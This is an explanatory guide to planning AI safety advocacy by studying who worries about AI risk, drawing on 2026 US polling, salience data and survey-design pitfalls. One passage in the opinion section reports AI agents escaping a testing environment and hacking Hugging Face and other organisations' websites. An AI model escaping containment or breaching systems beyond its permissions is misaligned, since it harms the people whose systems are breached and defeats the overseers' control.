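# Choosing an AI safety advocacy strategy by studying the people who worry about AI risk

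## Why advocates study the people who worry about AI risk

AI safety advocacy is organised work to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Some advocates brief legislators or work on safety inside AI companies. Others, such as the protest group PauseAI US, campaign in public for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. All of them have to decide whom to address, what to say and what to demand. A group can make these decisions by first surveying and interviewing the public to learn who worries about AI and why, then building its campaign on the answers, much as climate campaigners have done.

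Advocates need to study the people who worry about AI risk because what people tell pollsters doesn't match what they do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% of US adults polled by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from 24 to 28 September 2026 said AI was developing "too fast". Scaled up to the country, that is more than 150 million people. Yet Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said that her group's protests are often very small because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Her remark appears in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, which dates from late 2025, before the events that made AI more prominent in the news in 2026. It is harder to establish how many people write to their legislators or give money than how many attend a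 protest, but nothing suggests numbers close to those in the polls.

### Terms

Concern is what people report when asked whether AI, or a named harm from it, worries them. The headline of *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, states that 73% of respondents expressed concern about a potential threat from AI to human survival. Respondents count toward that figure even if they had never thought about the subject before the poll.

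Salience is how high an issue ranks for a person among all the issues they care about. A person can be very concerned about an issue and still rank it low. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) that in the same elections, voters took the side opposed to development in 40 of 41 local contests over data centres, the large computing facilities that run AI systems. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed construction and rejected 13 that would have helped it.

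The 1% is therefore poor evidence of indifference. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug makers, as industries that the Democrats should crack down on. Many voters seem to have held a firm view that seldom decided their choice of candidate, but they acted on it when they could vote on the issue directly. In the exit polls in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), however, over half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, though not the most crucial one. Both results are probably right, because it is easier for a voter to name something as one of several factors than as the deciding one.

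Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A proximate harm is one that people can already see or easily picture in their own lives, such as losing a job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup polling in which 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. One person can hold both kinds of worry. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press, but he said his main concern was jobs, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock.

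A segment is a group of people who answer several survey questions in similar ways. Researchers find segments by analyzing the answers rather than defining them in advance by age, sex or party. For example, if enough respondents expect AI to take jobs, doubt that it could cause extinction and still want strict rules, they might form a segment.

A policy ask is the specific thing a campaign wants a government or company to do. "Regulate AI" is too vague, because a legislator could claim that almost any vote achieved it. The 180-day moratorium on data centres that Maine voters approved in November is specific enough. So is the call by Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies deploy them.

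The mobilisation gap is the difference between the number of people who report concern and the number who act on it. If 6,400 of a town's 10,000 adults think AI is moving too fast and 30 have written to their representative about it, the gap is 6,370. Its size depends on what counts as acting, because voting is much easier than joining a protest. It also depends on whether people believe they can do anything. Theusch, for example, said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

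Some people in the field doubt that closing the gap would help. AI safety advocates have mostly worked behind the scenes, and Transformer credits that approach with results including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and safety testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. The writer Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would probably resort to crude slogans and confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, fears that if safety advocates allied with broader anti-AI groups, they would be outnumbered by passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He gives the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. But Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab thinks specialists underrate the public's ability to follow complex subjects. Gains made behind the scenes can also be lost, as when the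 Trump administration rescinded Biden's order. Audience research can't settle this dispute, but it can supply some of the relevant facts, such as whether people who oppose data centres also care about losing control of AI.

### US opinion in autumn 2026

Loss of control over AI had been in the news for months when the AP-NORC interviewers began their calls. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI community. Agents from major technology firms then breached websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies. In September OpenAI cancelled the October release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could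 catch up. President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. The major AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews.

Of the AP-NORC respondents, 27% thought the pace of AI development was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans answered "too fast", as did 70% of adults under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over.

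From 9 to 13 October, a newer national poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a different set of questions. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the main finding that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The Pulse of NH carried the full results, which include the shares who saw a "high risk" of particular harms from the growth of AI.

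| Harm rated a "high risk" | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People losing the ability to decide without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

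Extinction ranks last, but a third of adults is still a very large number for a harm that severe. The party gap is 13 points for losing the ability to decide, 16 for extinction, and 30 for inequality. At least on these figures, a campaign that wants support from both parties would do better to talk about dependence on AI than about inequality.

The worry was already widespread before the summer's events. In February, 63% of US adults said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The one-point difference between the two pollsters means little, because they worded their questions differently and Pew recorded 16% as not sure. But a large jump in the overall figure ought to have shown up despite these differences.

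The split between the parties may have changed. In a poll for the Economist from 29 May to 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answered "too quickly", a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC later found a gap of 22. Republicans may have followed the president, or the difference may come from the pollsters' methods. Other September polls disagree about how much views differ by party. In a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that views did not closely follow age or party, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were also gloomier about it in other respects. Days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". An advocacy group that picked its audience by party would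 pick a different one depending on the poll it used, which is a good reason to look for segments in people's answers instead.

### How an average misleads

Suppose pollsters in two countries ask everyone to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10. In the first country, everyone answers 5. In the second, half answer 9 and half answer 1. The mean is 5 in both, so the two publics would look identical in a headline about average concern.

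Suppose people write to a legislator only if their concern is 8 or higher. Then nobody in the first country writes, while half the people in the second will if somebody tells them where to write. A campaign in the first country has to raise everyone's concern by 3 points or find an action easy enough that mildly worried people will take it. Raising everyone from 5 to 6 would increase average concern but produce no letters. A campaign in the second country should first find the alarmed half and give them a policy to ask for. Broadcasting to everyone there would waste half the effort on people who do not care, and might irritate them into opposition.

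Real publics are messier than either of these, but the October poll contains a similar case. Adults were almost evenly split on AI's effect on them personally, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. But 15% called it "extremely" bad, while 3% called it "extremely" good. An advocacy group looking for volunteers would care much more about that 15% than about the even split.

A poll that asks only one question can also miss people who worry about AI. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that AI would be overused, could weaken personal connections and might make people lazy, but that the speed of its development did not really bother her. A poll that asked only about speed would count her as unworried.

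### Five decisions

Turning this kind of evidence into a strategy takes five decisions, each of which constrains the next.

1. Whom to study. The candidates include the general public, the concerned but inactive (people who report worry about AI but have taken no action on it) and the committed (people who already give time, money or their career to reducing AI risk). The committed are the easiest to reach, and a survey of them would reveal little about what might move a truck driver in Minnesota.

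2. What to measure. Concern, salience, beliefs about particular harms and past action are separate quantities. A group that had measured only concern before the midterms would have expected AI to decide many votes, and one that had measured only salience would have expected to lose the ballot contests.

3. How to group people. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities, but for different reasons. As the survey's researchers wrote in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% of respondents raised environmental damage when asked to explain the opposition in their own words, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility bills. An AI safety group that treated all the opponents as its natural supporters would be guessing about most of them.

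4. Which message and which policy ask to give each group. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI in her own work, wants protection for children and teenagers above all. A campaign could offer her exactly that, or could try to lead her from there to rules on the most powerful models. Penniman said he understood the idea of starting with children but favoured going for comprehensive oversight at once, because time is short. Whether people like Stewart would follow is something a group can test before it commits its budget.

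5. How to check the result. Polls taken before and after a campaign make a weak test, because other things happen in between. A group that had campaigned from February to September 2026 and watched the "too fast" figure would have seen it stand almost still, with no way of telling whether its work had failed or had offset a decline. To separate the campaign's effect from that of the news, the group needs to compare people who received its message with similar people who, by chance, did not, and to count what both did afterwards as well as what they said.

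## Deciding whose views to study

Before deciding whom to survey, an advocacy group should work out the steps by which it expects its work to change a decision. Campaigners call this a theory of change. A group without one will probably survey the general public, because polling firms make that easy. It may then find that its plan depended on a dozen legislative aides it knows nothing about.

### From theory of change to population

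The simplest way to write a theory of change is as a chain of actions: the advocacy group does one thing, so other people do another, so an official makes a particular decision. Each "so" is a guess about how somebody will behave. The people to study are the ones whose behaviour the group is least sure of.

| Chain | Whom to study |
| --- | --- |
| We brief a committee, so its members understand the risk, so they sponsor a bill | Legislators and their staff |
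| We publish test results, so researchers inside AI companies object to a release, so executives delay it | AI researchers |
| We train our volunteers, so they visit more legislators, so more legislators back the bill | The committed |
| We give worried people a draft letter, so they write to a senator, so she holds a hearing | The concerned but inactive |
| We run advertisements, so voters approve a ballot measure, so the state has to enforce it | The whole electorate |

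Advocacy doesn't have to work through government. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026), John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says advocates need to "make unsafe AI bad for business". A campaign based on that idea would study the people who pay for AI products and might ignore how they vote.

When a chain does run through government, staff can be more informative than voters. In mid-2025, an advocate commenting on the forum post *Shift resources to advocacy now* said that the Republican staffers they had met weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but were waiting for the Trump administration's official position. Advocates could learn this from a few conversations with staffers, but not from a survey of Republican voters.

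### The case for elites and specialists

People who want advocates to concentrate on officials and experts worry about the effects of the public taking sides on a technical subject. The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* describes how the public could divide into "pro-safety" and "anti-safety" camps, perhaps along party lines. Advocates would find it harder to work with the anti-safety party, and the pro-safety party's ideology would shape any resulting policy. The post also argues that persuading large numbers of people is hard without demagoguery, and that most people will only care about existential risk once AI has done severe and concrete harm, when it may be too late.

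The post's best examples are biological weapons and asteroid impacts, which officials deal with although hardly any voters demand it. The post is tentative, however, and concedes that climate activists built a popular movement around what was mainly a future risk.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht worries more about the precision of a movement's demands. Experts keep revising their views on which rules would reduce the risk because the technology keeps changing. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, its demand would now be unworkable. Specialists can drop such a demand quickly, but a movement's members may see a change of goal as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.

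Leicht also fears that opponents would dismiss genuine public worry as manufactured if AI safety funders had paid to organise it. He prefers organisations that speak for particular groups, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. A funder who took his advice would still need to study groups such as young people or artists, but would have little use for a survey of the whole electorate.

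A simpler argument is that a small number of people make most of the decisions, and advocates can reach many of them. In July 2026 the head of the think tank CeSIA estimated in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The post acknowledges that this is a guess by someone whose job is to arrange such conversations. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, gives firmer numbers. His organisation, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign for binding regulation. That is a high rate, although lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and supporting a campaign is less risky for them than defying their party in a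 vote.

### The case for the public

PauseAI, an international federation separate from PauseAI US, is more concerned with what happens after the briefing. It reports that Saskia Bricmont, a Member of the European Parliament, agreed with its position at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but said she could not act without public support. Elsewhere, PauseAI makes the weaker claim that she asked for more public support. PauseAI argues that a legislator can believe everything in a briefing and still do nothing, because she faces pressure from industry lobbyists and no opposing pressure from constituents. It therefore wants experts to make the argument and large numbers of ordinary people to show their support. It doesn't matter much if their letters are clumsy, because a legislator mainly needs to know that the writers will remember the issue at the next election.

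Many people who already work on AI safety agree that the field neglects the public. In mid-2025 BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed about 30 of them, mostly in the UK, at organisations ranging from think tanks to grassroots campaigns. Almost every organisation wanted more public-facing advocacy. Several interviewees said that a lack of public support was one of the main obstacles to meaningful policy.

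The people BlueDot interviewed disagreed about whether public pressure would help with the AI bill that the UK government was then planning. Some saw a rare opportunity, while others feared that forcing a bill through would waste political capital on weak rules or cause the UK's AI Security Institute to lose its privileged access to companies' models. Most still wanted AI to rank higher among voters' priorities, even without a specific policy to demand. The interviews are good evidence of what people in the field think it lacks, but much weaker evidence that more public work would change policy, because BlueDot did not interview the policymakers who would have to respond.

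Transformer criticises the AI safety field for talking to itself. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's mistakes, being "too insular" was among the main complaints. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. He and Sherman would reach those constituencies by talking about jobs, children and data centres, which raises a separate dispute about whether to lead with everyday harms or with extinction.

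*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum post from early in President Trump's second term, argues for focusing on the general public. It says that researchers, US officials and people who argue about AI online have mostly made up their minds but the public has not, and that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject. One commenter replied that machine-learning researchers change their views on these questions all the time. A group could check who is right by asking the same researchers the same questions a year apart.

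The two camps also disagree about three factual questions: whether legislators respond to opinions that voters hold but don't treat as a priority, whether AI will become a partisan issue, and whether a movement has time to grow.

### Do legislators respond to low-salience opinion?

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from President Trump's tax and spending bill. Leicht thinks the vote shows that public opinion already has an effect without a movement, because senators believed the opposition was genuine. The vote did match majority opinion. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58% of Americans wanted strict government regulation of AI. But 17 Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium, along with state legislators and attorneys general, and senators may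 have listened to them instead. Getting legislators to block a measure is also usually easier than getting them to start one, and PauseAI wanted Bricmont to start one.

Political scientists disagree about whose views shape policy in general. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that economic elites dominate US policy, while Paul Burstein found that public opinion affects policy, especially on issues that voters consider important.

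The November 2026 midterms gave legislators reason to think that AI was becoming such an issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that some members of Congress read the results as a mandate to act against the technology industry. Greg Casar, who chairs the congressional progressive caucus, said the new Democratic House majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. It is too early to know whether statements like his will lead to laws.

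Campaign spending is harder to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First, which favours stricter regulation, won their races. So did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, which favours lighter rules. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, so the win rates are weak evidence of what voters wanted.

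*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) identifies opposition to data centres as the force that helped shape key races, so voters did not necessarily have existential risk in mind either. A legislator could satisfy that opposition by restricting construction without regulating the models. A group that wants policy on the models should therefore ask legislators' staff what they think their voters want.

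### Will AI become a partisan issue?

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats, but this has already reversed. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) gives the share of each party, including independents who lean toward it, who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
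| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 7 points |

The gap between the parties was only about half as wide in 2026 as in 2023, but the changes within each party are more worrying for advocates who fear polarisation. Since 2023, concern has risen from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fallen by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it has not changed significantly among moderates in either party.

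Opinion on domestic policy has split less by party. In the April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation, and party made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Program for Public Consultation, reports that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans nationally favoured a new federal agency to oversee AI.

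Polls conflict on whether Republicans support international rules for AI. When Fox News made voters choose, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries and 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. But the Program for Public Consultation found that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Perhaps many Republicans dislike the general idea of coordination but accept a treaty with a stated purpose. An organisation that wants a treaty, such as PauseAI, should ask Republicans both questions before counting on their support.

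None of this shows that a mass movement would polarise the issue. The parties swapped positions while most AI safety advocates were still working behind the scenes, so avoiding the public evidently doesn't prevent polarisation. *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* concedes that advocates did little to make the topic political, but warns that public campaigns could make the polarisation worse. There may still be time to avoid a lasting split. In the AP-NORC poll from September 2026, reported by the Los Angeles Times, few Americans thought either party would handle AI better than the other.

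### Is there time for a movement to grow?

Lobbyists can start work immediately, without the years it usually takes to build a movement. *The current AI strategic landscape*, a forum post by a veteran of campaigns on economic equality and emissions, describes a fight against both governments and corporations as slow at best and expresses doubt that there is time for it.

Some evidence suggests that elite opinion is moving fast. According to a post by the head of CeSIA, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) by July 2026, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so about 15 months later, though such growth normally slows once the most receptive people have spoken. Discussing these topics also takes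 little commitment, and according to the same post, only about three members push for safety even when doing so is to their disadvantage.

Public opinion can also shift quickly, but campaigners can't choose when. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then stayed within two points of that level for three years. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, compares AI with nuclear power, where public preferences over regulation have been highly sensitive to salient events. PauseAI's plan relies on this sensitivity. It wants to have an organisation in place before the next such event, so that it can turn a surge of worry into pressure on governments. Surveys can't show whether that event will come in time, because that depends on how AI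 develops.

### Which audience do advocates neglect most?

In 2026 a contributor to a forum on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, compared three audiences for AI safety communication. The contributor rated each audience on how much it matters, how little others are doing to reach it, and how easily advocates could influence it.

| Audience | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
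| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | High, but indirect | High | Uncertain |
| Policymakers and regulators | High and direct | Medium | Medium to high, given access |
| Staff at leading AI companies | Very high per person | Low | Low |

The contributor tentatively concluded that the public is the most neglected audience and probably the most underrated. The contributor rated company staff low because they already know the arguments and commercial incentives keep them from acting. But these ratings are one person's judgement. The contributor looked for a rigorous analysis of this kind for AI safety, found none, and thought one would need interviews with experts and a map of what organisations spend on each audience.

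The "medium" rating for policymakers is easy to dispute. The head of CeSIA writes that colleagues have described institutions as "already covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023. Neglect alone is also a poor reason to choose an audience, because advocates may have ignored some people for lacking influence on the decision.

### Choosing questions that can change the plan

Before drafting a questionnaire, a group should write down which finding would lead to which strategy, and drop any question whose answer wouldn't affect that choice. It should also ask other groups what they have already measured. BlueDot's interviews suggest that one organisation can pay for expensive polling while others run campaigns without knowing the results exist.

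Suppose a group wants a state senator to hold a hearing on a bill that would require independent tests of powerful AI models. Its theory of change is that worried constituents will write to her, and she will decide the issue could win her votes and schedule the hearing. The group has drafted three questions.

The first, for the aides of ten senators who chair committees, is whether 200 letters from constituents would persuade their senator to hold a hearing. The group decides in advance that if at least six say yes, it will organise letters. If fewer do, it will spend its money on briefings and won't survey constituents.

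The second question, for worried constituents, is whether they will write to the senator. People often promise more than they do, so the group sends a draft letter to 1,000 constituents and counts how many post it. If 20 do, sending the draft to 10,000 similar people should produce about 200 letters. If only two do, the group would need to reach 100,000 people to get as many letters. It can't afford that, so it will switch to briefings.

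The third question, for everyone in the district, is how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century. The group would do the same thing whether the average answer was 5% or 50%, so it drops the question. If the group were still deciding whether the draft letter should mention extinction, the question would be worth asking.

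## Measuring how many people are worried, and how much

Four polls of Americans published between October 2025 and September 2026 each produced a figure of 63%, but they measured different things. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey by the campaign group Demand Progress, found that 63% of adults believed AI could be used dangerously in the next few years. Fox News found in December that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI. In February, Pew Research Center found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and in September, Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Only the Fox News poll comes close to supporting the claim that "63% of Americans are worried about AI", and it left out adults who aren't registered to vote.

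### Five meanings of "worried"

Someone worried about AI may think a harm is likely, think it would be very bad, expect it soon, think about it often, or rank it above other issues. A survey needs a separate question for each of these.

| Quantity | Model question |
| --- | --- |
| Likelihood | How likely or unlikely is it that AI will cause human extinction in the next 50 years? |
| Severity | If AI took over most of the work in your occupation, how good or bad would that be for you? |
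| Timing | When, if ever, do you expect AI to be able to do most of your job? |
| Frequency of thought | On how many of the past seven days did you worry about AI? |
| Rank (salience) | What are the two most important issues facing the country? |

Asking how bad an outcome would be is more useful for more immediate harms than for extinction, which nearly everyone would call very bad. For example, a woman two years from retirement may think AI will probably take over her occupation but not mind much. The question about how AI ranks among people's concerns should come before any mention of AI and should not include a list of issues to choose from.

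Most pollsters ask how "concerned" people are, which mixes several of these quantities. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. "Very concerned" could be an honest answer from someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but terrible, or from someone who loses sleep over it.

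Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that does opinion polling, made this objection and measured the quantities separately in its own poll of 2,444 US adults that month. In their daily lives, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Only 9% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, rising to 22% within 50 years. YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The difference between "somewhat" and "moderately" may explain part of the gap between the two polls, but the rise from 9% to 22% came from the time limit alone.

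When Rethink Priorities asked people for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. In a separate Rethink Priorities survey the same year, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People can hold both views without contradiction, because a threat can deserve attention without being the most likely one. But a campaign that knew only the second result would badly overestimate how readily AI comes to mind.

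An ambiguous question can still show change if pollsters repeat it word for word. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. People probably understood "concerned" in much the same way in both years.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) has the best data on how likelihood relates to salience, because its pollsters measured both in the same people. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared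 with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers rough, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on whether voters ranked AI highly. Most of those who did must have had some other reason. The headline is wrong to say that voters "don't care", however, because people can care about AI and still rank two other issues above it.

Salience also depends on the question. In a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June by the London research firm Public First, just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security (reported in GZERO Media, 2026). That is several times The Argument's 6%, and the 1% whose votes AI drove in the midterms is lower still. The surveys differed in the questions used as well as the countries covered. A person can expect AI to become a serious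 problem by 2031 while worrying more about prices today.

### What the Politico poll measured

Public First also conducted the Politico poll, surveying 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) gives the results for all respondents and for those who voted for the right or the left in the 2024 presidential election.

| Answer | All adults | Right | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
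| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| | | | |
| Pause development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know | 22% | 16% | 13% |

The first three rows add up to Politico's 63%. Common Dreams reported this as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, and Landymore (2026) reported it as terror in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But the question was about the size of the risk, and someone can judge a risk to be moderate without feeling frightened. Without the "moderate" group, the total also drops to 37%. One respondent might use "moderate" for a 1% chance and another for a 30% chance, and people who have no idea may choose it because it seems like a safe answer.

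Other pollsters who asked about extinction in 2026 got very different totals.

| Question | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac, September) | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September) | 63% |
| At least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico, September) | 37% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October) | 33% |
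| Extinction because of AI is likely (The Argument, May to June, registered voters) | 27% |

The percentages fall as the answers require a stronger judgement. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 38% were "very" concerned, close to the 37% and 33% further down the table. So around a third of US adults seem to take the possibility very seriously. A similar number of others will say they are worried if a pollster offers a milder answer.

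The pause question has a different weakness. Each option came with a reason, according to two foreign reports of the poll, Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). People could say that AI was already good enough, so developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because of the significant benefits. Someone who wants a pause but hopes for better medical AI would have to say that AI is already good enough, which she doesn't believe. Someone who wants development to slow down has no matching option. When Quinnipiac offered four options later that month, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans preferred slowing to stopping. Some of Politico's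 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown too if offered one.

Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Support for the pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the UK. On average across the six countries, 12% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, so Americans were more likely than most to choose that answer.

### Wording that pushes people towards an answer

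Some people agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, to be polite or to finish sooner, which survey researchers call agreement bias. In a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 61% of US adults agreed that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, almost three times as many as disagreed. Rethink Priorities instead used a scale that started at "not at all likely", and that was the most common answer.

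Pollsters can measure the bias with a split sample, which randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question. Suppose 61% of one half agree that "AI threatens the future of humanity", and 50% of the other half agree that "AI does not threaten the future of humanity". Then at least 11% of people would have agreed with both statements, and the 61% is too high. Pollsters can also ask about a threat that few people should take seriously. In 2023 YouGov found that 25% of Americans called extinction by alien invasion at least somewhat likely. Some of them no doubt meant it, but their number makes the 44% for AI look less impressive.

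A balanced question offers both sides instead of presenting a statement. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Up to 89% could truthfully have said yes if Pew had asked "Are you concerned about AI?", and up to 46% if it had asked "Are you excited about AI?"

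People with mixed feelings may also explain why two international surveys seem to contradict each other. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that across 18 high-income countries, a median of 40% were more concerned than excited and 14% were more excited than concerned. In 18 middle-income countries, the medians were 31% and 13%. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), published the same month, reports Gallup's finding that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. How pollsters count these people could determine which side appears to lead. Pew and Gallup also surveyed different sets of countries, so this explanation is plausible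 but unproven.

The introduction to a question can also influence people's answers. Before asking about a pause in 2023, YouGov told some respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for one. Rethink Priorities mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. It found 51% support, compared with 58% to 61% for YouGov. The introductions may not explain this gap, because YouGov tried three versions and the one that mentioned opposition still got 60%. The two organisations also drew their respondents from different panels, which could account for much of the difference. Comparisons within one survey are much better evidence about wording than comparisons between surveys.

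How a poll describes AI may matter more. Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of US adults expected more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's phrase might make people think of hostile machines, but its own poll also gave people more levels of good and harm to choose from.

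Demand Progress asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. The examples gave people frightening possibilities they might never have thought of, and the word "could" let them say yes if they thought a dangerous use was merely possible. Surprisingly, 17% still said no. A group that wants to know whether people worry about AI-designed weapons should ask about them directly, and separately ask about danger in general without giving examples.

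### Opinions formed on the spot

People usually answer survey questions even when they have never considered them. Explicitly offering "not sure" as an answer helps guard against this. When Pew offered it in a question about AI and jobs, a median of 22% in high-income countries and 34% in middle-income countries chose it. A median of 28% in the middle-income countries had heard nothing at all about AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) warns that opinion may still be forming.

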